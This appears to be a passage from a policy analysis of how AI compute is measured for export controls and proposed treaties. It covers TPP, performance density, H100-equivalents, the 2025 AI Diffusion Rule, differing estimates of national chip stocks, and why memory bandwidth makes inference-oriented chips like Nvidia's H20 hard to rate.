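The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers use in modern processes. It excludes memory dies.

Density works against splitting because it stays the same when a designer divides a chip into smaller ones. The H100 has a die area of 814 mm² and a density of 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4 because its die would also be a quarter of the size.

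The 2023 rule combined the two measures into two tiers. The stricter one, 3A090.a, covers the chips that worried the bureau most. The other, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. For chips that makers design or market for data centres, the thresholds are:

| TPP | Density for the strict tier | Density for the lower tier | Die area needed to escape both |
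|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | – | no escape |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | more than 1,500–3,000 mm² |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | more than 500–750 mm² |
| under 1,600 | – | – | any area |

The last column is TPP divided by the lowest controlled density. Current lithography machines can print a single die of at most about 860 mm², so a chip with a TPP above 2,400 would need at least two large dies to avoid the controls, and most of that silicon would be wasted. Between 1,600 and 2,400, one large, slow die is enough, and chips below 1,600 are not controlled at all. A chip with a tenth of an H100's performance would have a TPP of 1,582 and would not be controlled, but its buyer would need ten packages, each with its own memory and links, to match one H100.

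Nvidia's next products for China were close to these thresholds. According to Nvidia's specifications, the L20 has a TPP of 1,912 on a 609 mm² die, for a density of 3.14 against a limit of 3.2. The smaller L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just under the 1,600 floor, and the H20 has 2,368, just under 2,400.

3A090 exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 5090D, which has the same number of general-purpose cores, the same 32 GB of memory and the same memory bandwidth, but a lower limit on AI arithmetic that gives it a TPP of 4,750.

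None of this was illegal, and it is predictable when a rule restricts some properties of a chip and not others. A state that designs its own chips could do the same under a treaty.

Performance density matters much less for a national total than for a per-chip threshold. If every chip is counted, a state gains nothing by splitting one chip into four quarter-sized ones, because the four add up to the same amount. Splitting helps only if the agreement leaves some chips out. If it excluded every chip below a TPP of 1,600, for example, a state would have a reason to build its stock out of chips that score 1,599.

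### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the closest thing to a system of national accounts in one unit. This US rule, published on 15 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, limited how much TPP most countries, and many companies, could acquire through 2027. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

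The rule required a licence to export strict-tier chips to any country, but divided countries into three groups. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. For China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, officials would continue to refuse licences by default. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, received an allocation.

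Each country's allocation was 790,000,000 TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, regardless of its population or economy. At 15,824 TPP per chip, that is 49,924 H100s. Officials would presume approval for licence applications until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%.

Smaller orders could go ahead without a licence under an exception called Low Processing Performance. It allowed one buyer to receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year from all exporters combined, which is 1,699 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. The exception covered only direct exports to the owner, without distributors. Exporters had to notify the bureau in advance of any shipment of about 200 H100s or more, and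 buyers had to report when they reached the annual limit.

Large data-centre operators could apply for approval as validated end users, which required strict security measures. Operators based in the United States or the allied countries could seek a single worldwide approval, with limits set as shares of the TPP they owned. They could place at most 25% of their TPP outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their TPP in the United States.

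Other operators could seek approval for one country at a time, with a limit that rose each quarter until 2027. The table converts the main limits into H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100 SXM chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country with full assurances, 2025–27 | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Approved company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
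| The same, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The bureau said it based the company limits on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models, and set them about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced training to need. Nearly every limit comes to a round number of H100s, so officials probably thought in H100s and converted the result to TPP. Using TPP let them apply the limits to any other chip without writing a conversion table.

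The country totals were incomplete because each approved company had a separate limit that did not count towards the country's allocation. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, and by 2027 a single one could have held more than six times that country's allocation.

The country total also left out small orders, because the bureau planned to add up only the TPP it had licensed. Thirty unrelated buyers, each importing the most the exception allowed, could have brought in 807 million TPP in one year, more than the three-year allocation.

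The method of adding up also had gaps. Applicants had to sum the TPP of every chip in an order and attach the purchase order, and the bureau would keep a running total for each country from these submissions. The rule described the allocation as an installed base, meaning the chips in place, so chips that a country lost, broke, moved or resold would drop out of its account. But chips exported before 2025 were never counted, although they were also in place. The period was unclear too, because the preamble described adding up licences within a calendar year, while the regulation called for a cumulative total from 2025.

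The allocation covered only chips in the strict tier, so 100,000 L20s, with a combined 191 million TPP, would have used none of a country's allowance. Chips that the country made itself or bought from a supplier outside US jurisdiction would not have counted either.

The same TPP also corresponded to different amounts of computing power depending on the generation of chip. A country could have used its 790 million TPP for 49,900 H100s, 13,200 B300s or 5,600 Rubins. The H100s, the oldest of the three, would have been best for training in 16-bit formats, with 49 million TFLOP/s of dense FP16 arithmetic, compared with 33 million for the B300s and 23 million for the Rubins. In FP4, the B300s and the Rubins would each have provided 197 million TFLOP/s, and the H100s 99 million, because they would have run FP4 values at 8-bit speed.

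The allocations were never enforced. Industry and several US partners had protested against the rule, and in May 2025, under the Trump administration, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau also promised to formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement.

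The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and rescinded most of the 2025 framework. The bureau kept the worldwide reach of its rules on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. It also kept TPP as the unit, and the new rule requires a licence when a data centre provides certain foreign customers with more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

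The Diffusion Rule shows that an agency can write national limits in TPP and give companies workable instructions for adding up their orders. It is weaker evidence that states would accept one another's totals. The United States, as the supplier, set the limits alone, tracked the totals from its own licences and placed no limit on its own stock. No other country had to declare anything, and there was no time to find out how buyers would have adapted.

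### How much weight a rated peak can bear

The strongest practical argument for TPP is that it follows from a chip's design. An H100 SXM has 528 tensor cores, the units that do matrix arithmetic. Each completes 512 FP16 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second:

528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion = 989 trillion operations per second

An engineer can calculate Total Processing Performance (TPP) from the design documents before the factory has made any chips. The calculation requires no agreed test program, and the result does not depend on who writes the software or how well. TPP can also be added up without further assumptions, so a site's TPP is the sum of the TPP of its chips, and a country's TPP is the sum of the TPP of its sites.

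Because TPP uses each chip's highest-scoring format, dividing a stock's TPP by any format's bit length also gives a ceiling on the stock's dense speed in that format, whatever mix of chips it contains. A stock of 790 million TPP cannot exceed 49.4 million TFLOP/s in FP16. It would need at least 5.6 hours in FP16, or 2.8 hours in FP8, to do 10^24 FLOP, the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The ceiling is loose for chips like Rubin, whose real FP16 speed is less than half of what its TPP would allow. But for a rule against large training runs, overestimating speed is safer than underestimating it.

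That safety depends on an honest rating. The 2023 notes take the maker's highest claim in a manual or brochure as the peak rate. This works for companies like Nvidia, which want their chips to look fast and whose customers would notice a false figure. A state that makes chips for its own use has no customers to impress and might not publish a brochure. It could also rate its chips at a low clock speed, declare the lower TPP and raise the clock speed later.

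US rules already have one way to handle missing or doubtful ratings. According to Morrison Foerster, when a factory handles certain advanced chips from a designer that the bureau has not approved, it must presume that they belong in the strict tier unless it can show otherwise. A treaty could similarly assign a high default score, and a declaring state that wanted a lower one would have to open up its designs.

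TPP measures only arithmetic, so the 40 GB and 80 GB A100 have the same score, and no default can fix that. The Bureau of Industry and Security has not relied on TPP alone. When it revised its review of weaker chips bound for China in January 2025, it told reviewers to check whether a chip's TPP exceeded 2,800 and whether its memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 GB per second. A year later, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

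TPP also doesn't account for software. If two states declare the same TPP, but one runs its chips at 40% of peak and the other at 30%, the first gets a third more work from the same total. Adding utilization to the unit would capture this, but utilization changes with every program and software update, and a state could lower its declared total by running its chips badly during an inspection. It seems better to keep the rated peak as the unit and leave delivered speed for analysts to consider separately.

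A state could still design around a TPP cap, most simply by removing a chip's highest-scoring number format, since that format alone sets the chip's score. A B300 without its FP4 mode would score 40,000 instead of 60,000 but would be just as fast in FP8 and FP16. A state that trained its models in those formats could remove the FP4 mode from its next chip and hold 50% more chips under the same cap. If it removed the circuits, the lower score would be fair because the chip could do less. If it only switched them off in software, an update could restore the FP4 mode, and inspectors would need access to the chip's design or firmware to tell the difference.

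## H100-equivalents and their differing conversion tables

An H100-equivalent is a chip's score on some measure divided by an H100's score on the same measure. Many public estimates of national compute use this unit. Epoch AI uses it in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, because a number of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a total in operations per second. Epoch picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

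Dividing by the H100's score does not change any comparison between countries. Suppose state A's chips total 9.89 million TFLOP/s in FP16 and state B's total half that. Dividing by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s gives 10,000 and 5,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by the A100's 312 TFLOP/s gives about 31,700 and 15,850 A100-equivalents. State A has twice as much either way. The ratio can change only if the parties pick a different score to divide, such as 8-bit speed. Publishers of H100-equivalents have picked different scores.

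### MIRI's two versions

MIRI first defined the H100-equivalent in a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty equates the unit with one H100 SXM, 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a TPP of 15,840. The later draft by Scher and colleagues uses a TPP of 15,824. The earlier figure is higher because it rounds 989 TFLOP/s up to 990 before multiplying by 16 bits. The correction makes the unit 0.1% smaller, which would add about 15,000 units to a world total of 15 million.

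By coincidence, 15,840 has two meanings in the first version. It is the TPP of one H100 and also the combined FP16 speed, in TFLOP/s, of sixteen H100s, the draft's threshold for covered chip clusters. A drafter who mistakenly wrote the threshold as "15,840 TPP" would make it sixteen times too strict.

A bigger problem is that FP16 speed and TPP agree for the H100 but not for some newer chips. It takes seven B300s or four Rubins to exceed 16 H100-equivalents by FP16 speed, but only five B300s or two Rubins by TPP. The first version partly settles this by basing the threshold on the sum of each chip's TPP, but it gives only the formula, not the US rule that a chip's highest-scoring format counts. A B300 scores 60,000 in FP4 but 40,000 in FP16, so a state that used FP16 could keep six in a room without declaring them.

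### Epoch AI's 8-bit measure

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. It accepts either FP8 or INT8, so it can include older chips such as the A100, which has no FP8 mode. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch chose 8 bits because it understands that AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and running finished models (inference).

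According to Epoch AI, the choice of format usually makes little difference, because a chip's speed tends to double when the number of bits halves. The table compares six chips on three measures, using their makers' specifications and, for the Ascend 910C, Cottier and Bye's estimate.

| H100-equivalents per chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed (Epoch) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
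| AMD MI250X | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The A100 and the 910C follow Epoch's rule, and each keeps the same value in every column. The TPU v4 and the MI250X process 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones, so Epoch's measure halves their value. The MI250X therefore ranks above the A100 in 16-bit speed and below it in 8-bit speed.

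The differences matter more for the newest chips because companies are buying so many of them. A hundred thousand Rubins would count as about 400,000 H100-equivalents by FP16 speed and 880,000 by Epoch's measure.

Epoch has to estimate how many chips exist before it can convert them, and its method differs by maker. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by estimated prices. For Google, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and a model of what each chip costs to make. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one disclosure about the Trainium2 chip, and for Huawei on the estimates of outside analysts. Epoch has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Amazon figures. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

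Nvidia has published totals that allow a partial check of Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI reads the Blackwell figure as a count of dies, at two per GPU, which makes 3 million GPUs. Its model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia discloses more than any other maker, but the Blackwell estimate is still about 15% too low.

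Epoch simplifies the conversion by grouping similar models. It groups the H200 with the H100, which doesn't distort totals in H100-equivalents because the two chips differ mainly in memory. It counts the weaker B100 as a B200, which slightly overstates the total. It also gives all Blackwell GPUs the speed rating of those in Nvidia's combined processor-and-GPU systems, which is 10% higher than the rating of the same GPUs sold separately.

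For Huawei's chips, the conversion factor itself is uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the top of the range for Huawei's 910B in early 2024 is 1.4 times the bottom when measured in chips, but 1.7 times when measured in H100-equivalents, because Epoch is unsure of the average chip's specifications. For A100s sold in early 2022, the ratio is 1.7 in both units, which means Epoch treats the conversion factor of 0.315 as exact.

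### ChinaTalk's count of China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch's 8-bit measure to add up the compute available to China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 121,077 A800s and 116,423 H800s, two models Nvidia made for the Chinese market, before the United States restricted both in October 2023.

The A800 has the A100's arithmetic speed, 624 trillion INT8 operations per second, and the H800 has the H100's:

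A800: 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.3153, and 121,077 × 0.3153 = 38,175 H100-equivalents

H800: 1,979 ÷ 1,979 = 1, and 116,423 × 1 = 116,423 H100-equivalents

The two purchases included almost the same number of chips, but the H800s supply three quarters of the combined capacity. Nvidia had slowed the links between chips on both models to satisfy the export rule of October 2022. The slower links do not affect the result, because the A800 has the same conversion factor as the A100, and the H800 has the same factor as the H100.

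ChinaTalk's full estimate has four parts:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

More than a third of the total is outside China. Under a rule like MIRI's, which assigns clusters to the state with jurisdiction over them, China would declare about 1.8 million, and Malaysia and other host countries would declare the rest.

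Some of the factors are rough. For 2024, ChinaTalk counts 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that smugglers moved mostly H100s and H200s. It also appears to use a single average factor for each of nine smaller Chinese makers. Together they had sold almost 1.2 million chips, or about 204,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's sales data include just one of the nine, Cambricon, so an analyst who used Epoch's data alone would miss about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

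Even two tables built on the same formula can disagree. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch's data for the Ascend 910B, counts 600,000 chips as 201,798 H100-equivalents, or 0.336 each. Epoch's January 2026 table gives 0.354, which would add about 10,000 to the total. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's figure, in the same unit.

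Honest declarations would remove most of the uncertainty about chip numbers, since each state knows what it owns, so more of the remaining disagreement would come from the choice of measure. For example, a reader's comment below ChinaTalk's article links to a Chinese government speech that reportedly put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. The comment does not mention a number format. If the speech meant dense FP16, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside the country, but it equals about 800,000 if the speech meant dense 8-bit operations.

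### World and national totals

The best-known total in this unit is Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to 8 January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the total uses peak 8-bit speed and covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk cites a later Epoch total of 20 million.

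Epoch has published two growth rates that are easy to confuse. The total stock grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022, doubling every seven months. The newer rate is for the compute added to the stock each quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that these additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. A treaty that let national stocks grow at a fixed yearly rate would have to specify which of the two rates it used.

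Some forecasts in H100-equivalents are hard to check because they don't specify a number format. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027 and defines the unit by "processing performance". Ten million Rubins would count as 40 million H100-equivalents in FP16 and 88 million in 8-bit operations, so the forecast could fail when measured in FP16 but come close in 8-bit.

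Epoch AI's latest national figures, from late 2026, are shares of the world total. *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. These shares come from customs records and domestic production data, so they reflect where chips are, regardless of who uses them. Applying them to the January total of 15 million H100-equivalents would give the United States 10.8 million and China 1.5 million, though both stocks have grown since then.

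Other comparisons give different ratios. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of AI supercomputers and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Its data covered only large installations. Epoch's newer figures for the two countries' shares give about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one to argue that the United States could slow its most advanced AI development without losing its lead.

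Changing the measure could produce a difference of that size without anyone buying a chip. Suppose the American stock is 7.2 times China's in 8-bit speed, B300s make up half of the American total, and China has none. Under TPP, each B300 counts for 1.5 times as much. If the older chips on both sides keep their values, the American stock becomes 9.0 times China's.

### The case for counting operations, and the reply

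Scher and colleagues base the unit on arithmetic speed because they consider it the most important property of an AI chip, and memory less important. This suits an agreement whose main limits are on training, since speed determines how soon a cluster could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit.

The time a cluster needs to reach the training limit depends on the number format it uses, because MIRI's first version counts operations differently in its training limits and in its unit for chips. For a training run, it counts either the FP16-equivalent operations or all operations in whatever format the run uses, whichever is higher. A 4-bit operation therefore counts as much toward the limit as a 16-bit one, but TPP, the unit for chips, gives it only a quarter of the weight. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit in FP16, but only one year in FP8. A cluster with the same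 total TPP, made of chips whose TPP is based on their FP4 performance, would need six months in FP4.

Critics accept that processing performance matters for training but object to using it for everything else. ChinaTalk considers H100-equivalents a better measure of training capacity than of inference capacity, and cites Nvidia's H20, which counts as only 0.15 of an H100 but is arguably better at inference. AI 2027 also considers processing performance most relevant to training, but calls it a strong proxy for inference too.

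Newer evidence supports the critics. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li compares the world's 8-bit compute with its capacity to run AI agents, using an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Compute grew 2.6× in a year and agent capacity grew 4.6×, so a total in H100-equivalents would have missed a large part of the increase. Comparisons between countries are not necessarily wrong as a result, because if every country's chips had improved equally, the ratios between countries would be the same on both measures. The ratios would differ if one country had bought chips suited to inference and another had not.

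Epoch calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, though it regards operations per second as the most useful single measure. That seems right for an agreement that limits training, but an agreement about how many AI agents a state may run would need a different or additional measure.

### What an annex would have to fix

A treaty that limited a state to, say, a million H100-equivalents would need an annex defining the unit. The table lists some points the annex could leave open by accident and how much difference each would make.

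| Point left open | Two possible readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Which H100 is the base | SXM module or PCIe card | FP16 totals 31% higher with the card |
| Which speed counts | Rubin in FP16 or in 8-bit operations | 4.0 or 8.8 per chip |
| Whether sparsity counts | Dense or sparse rate | Up to double |
| Which version of a chip | Blackwell GPU in a combined system or sold separately | About 10% |
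| Which makers count | With or without China's nine smaller makers | 204,000 |
| Whose compute it is | ChinaTalk's total with or without remote access | 2.8 or 1.8 million |

The base chip would distort a comparison if one state divided by the module's speed and the other by the card's.

The annex could settle the first four points by listing a factor for every chip model, identified by its full part number, so that no state would have to apply the formula itself. It should also specify the number of decimal places. Rounding the A800's factor from 0.3153 to 0.32 adds about 570 H100-equivalents to ChinaTalk's figure, more than 35 times MIRI's threshold for a covered cluster.

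The annex would also need a common reporting date and rules for when a chip enters and leaves the total. Epoch tries to count chips once they are ready for installation and does not subtract retired chips, so its totals would not be comparable with a declaration of working chips only.

Epoch can publish a range when it is unsure of a Huawei chip's specifications, but a conversion table needs a single number. The parties would have to agree on one, either by testing sample chips or by bargaining.

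## Memory bandwidth and chips built for inference

Nvidia's H20 would be one of the hardest entries to agree on in such a table. Based on its specifications, it counts as 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed and 1.19 by memory bandwidth, so a million H20s equal either 150,000 H100s or about 1.2 million. Which figure better reflects the chip's usefulness depends on the task, and engineers can work this out with a simple model.

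### The roofline model

The roofline model gives an upper limit on a chip's speed for a particular task. *RooflineBench* (2026) states it as a formula:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (operational intensity × memory bandwidth)

Operational intensity is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a slope and then turns flat, like the edge of a roof. The turning point is the peak speed divided by the bandwidth:

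H100 SXM: 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 295 operations per byte

Memory bandwidth limits the H100's speed below 295 operations per byte, and arithmetic limits it above that. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives a turning point of 214 for the H100 NVL, which has slower arithmetic and faster memory than the SXM module. The H20's turning point is only 37.

Decoding for a single user has an arithmetic intensity far below all of these. In FP16, each parameter takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. At that intensity, an H100 can do at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. In 8-bit formats the intensity is about 2, which fits the range of one to two in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

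Prefill is usually limited by compute speed rather than memory bandwidth. If a prompt has 4,000 tokens, the chip can use each parameter 4,000 times after reading it once, so the intensity is about 4,000. For a model with 70 billion parameters, processing the prompt takes 560 trillion operations. At full FP16 speed, eight H100s would need 0.07 seconds and eight H20s would need 0.47 seconds, and faster memory would not shorten either time. But *SPAD* (2025), a design study for separate prefill and decode chips, finds that memory bandwidth matters more when prompts are very short or very long.

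Batching, or serving many users together, moves decode up the slope because the users share each read of the parameters. With 100 users, the intensity rises to about 100. If only the parameters had to be read from memory, an H100 would reach its turning point at 295 users and an H20 at 37.

But the model also keeps a record of each conversation, the KV cache, and reads it for every new token. Users generally can't share these caches, so each extra user adds memory traffic as well as arithmetic. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) shows that the intensity therefore approaches a ceiling as more users join, and that the ceiling is lower for longer conversations. For the model layer and the two GPUs in its analysis, the turning point was 5 to 22 times higher than the ceiling, so memory bandwidth limited decode at every batch size.

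If the same 70-billion-parameter model needs 2 GB of cache per user, each extra user adds 140 billion operations and 2 GB of traffic per token. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 70 operations per byte, however many users are served at once. This limit is below the H100's turning point but above the H20's. The table gives the theoretical maximum for eight-chip servers, leaving out delays between chips and the arithmetic done on the caches.

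| Simultaneous users | Eight H100s, tokens/s | Eight H20s, tokens/s | Faster server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 | 225 | H20, by 19% |
| 64 | 6,400 | 7,640 | H20, by 19% |
| 120 | 8,460 | 8,460 | equal |
| 250 | 10,470 | 8,460 | H100, by 24% |

The H20 server stops improving at about 80 users, when it reaches its arithmetic limit, while the H100 server keeps improving until its memory is full at 250 users. Which chip is better for inference therefore depends on how many users share the server.

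### How the H20 came about

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US export rule of October 2023. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported in early November that samples existed and mass production would begin within a month. It also said the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* repeats the 20% figure but links the chip's advantage to small batches. The 20% figure is almost exactly the gap in bandwidth between the two chips, and it matches the first two rows of the table.

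According to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, the H20 has 96 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s and an FP16 speed of 148 TFLOP/s. It has 20% more memory than the H100 because it uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of five. Nvidia cut 41% of the cores, which is the reason the analysis gives for the lower speed, but this explains only part of it because the remaining 59% would still reach about 580 TFLOP/s. Nvidia must also have slowed the remaining cores' matrix arithmetic to roughly a quarter of the normal rate.

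If the H20's die is as large as the H100's, its performance density is 2.9, which is low enough for a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to escape the controls. Switching off circuits lowers the density without affecting the memory, because those circuits still take up die area.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These chips count as 223,658 H100-equivalents by 8-bit arithmetic but nearly 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is about the same as ChinaTalk's arithmetic-based estimate for all AI chips inside China.

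By then, critics were arguing that the export rules had missed an important chip, Nvidia's H20. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wanted the government to block pending orders for another 1.3 million of them. US rules already barred shipments for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and IFP calculated that the buyers would need around 500 separate data centres to stay below that limit. Shortly afterwards, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the company expected a charge of $5.5 billion and that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308.

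The administration reversed course within three months of banning unlicensed sales. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that it told Nvidia in July 2025 that sales could resume, and later announced a 15% fee on them. Meanwhile, China was warning its companies not to buy American chips. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* dates the H20 licences to August and puts the revenue from them at about $60 million. The final charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments was $4.5 billion.

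In 2026 the debate shifted to the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s (*The 1/W Law*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's Hopper generation in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Together, those H200s have 2.7 times the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s that ChinaTalk counted, but less than half the H20s' combined memory bandwidth.

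### What the H20 delivers in practice

In published tests with large batches, the H20 was much slower than the H100. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that each H20 server running DeepSeek-R1 read 16,500 prompt tokens and produced 5,700 answer tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 for each server with eight H100s. The H100 server was 3.2 times as fast at reading prompts (prefill) and 3.9 times as fast at producing answers (decode), although its memory was slower.

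The H20 test used longer prompts (4,096 tokens) than the H100 test (2,000), and longer prompts slow both stages. DeepSeek's models also compress the KV cache, which reduces memory traffic and favours chips with faster arithmetic. A second comparison gives a smaller gap. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own service produced 1,850 tokens per second on each H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. An H20 in the LMSYS test produced about 710 tokens per second.

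The H20's prefill result is still better than its rated speed suggests, since the H100's peak arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so prefill takes roughly 74 billion operations per token. On that basis, the H20s reached about half of their FP8 peak and the H100s about a quarter, because a chip with a lower peak is easier to use fully.

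With one user at a time, the H20 looks much stronger. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) measured 271 tokens per second on a server with a 141 GB version of the H20, compared with a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's B300. The B300 has about 17 times the H20's FP16 speed but was only 1.42 times as fast in this comparison.

The next table converts one million H20s into H100 equivalents by each measure. The ranges come from comparing the LMSYS H20 test with the H100 and H800 results.

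| Measure | One million H20s, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| TPP (2.37 billion in total) | 150,000 |
| Measured decode, large batches | 260,000–390,000 |
| Measured prefill | 320,000–510,000 |
| Chip count | 1,000,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,190,000 |
| Memory capacity | 1,200,000 |

When this model runs in large batches, TPP undercounts the H20 by a factor of two or three, and memory bandwidth overcounts it by at least as much.

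### Chips for a single stage

The H20's imbalance came from an export rule, but chipmakers now design similar imbalances on purpose. Large services often run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another, so neither group needs to be good at both.

A prefill chip can use cheaper memory. Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX for prefill, with GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, instead of HBM. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes how it would work alongside ordinary Rubin GPUs, which would handle decode. This arrangement would waste less memory bandwidth during prefill but would still leave much of the decode GPUs' arithmetic capacity idle.

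Huawei's roadmap of September 2025 included two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor die. The 950PR, for prefill, would have 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the 950DT, for decode and training, would have 4 TB/s. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, count the Ascend 950 as half an H100 without distinguishing between the two. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but the 950DT should be worth up to 2.5 times as much as the 950PR for decode.

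Google has also split its newest TPU generation into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Google's specifications list 12,600 TFLOP/s in FP4 and 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the 8t, and 10,100 TFLOP/s and 8.6 TB/s for the 8i. The table converts these chips using makers' announced figures and adds the earlier TPU v6e, which has fast arithmetic but comparatively slow memory.

| Chip | TPP, H100 = 1 | Memory bandwidth, H100 = 1 |
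|---|---|---|
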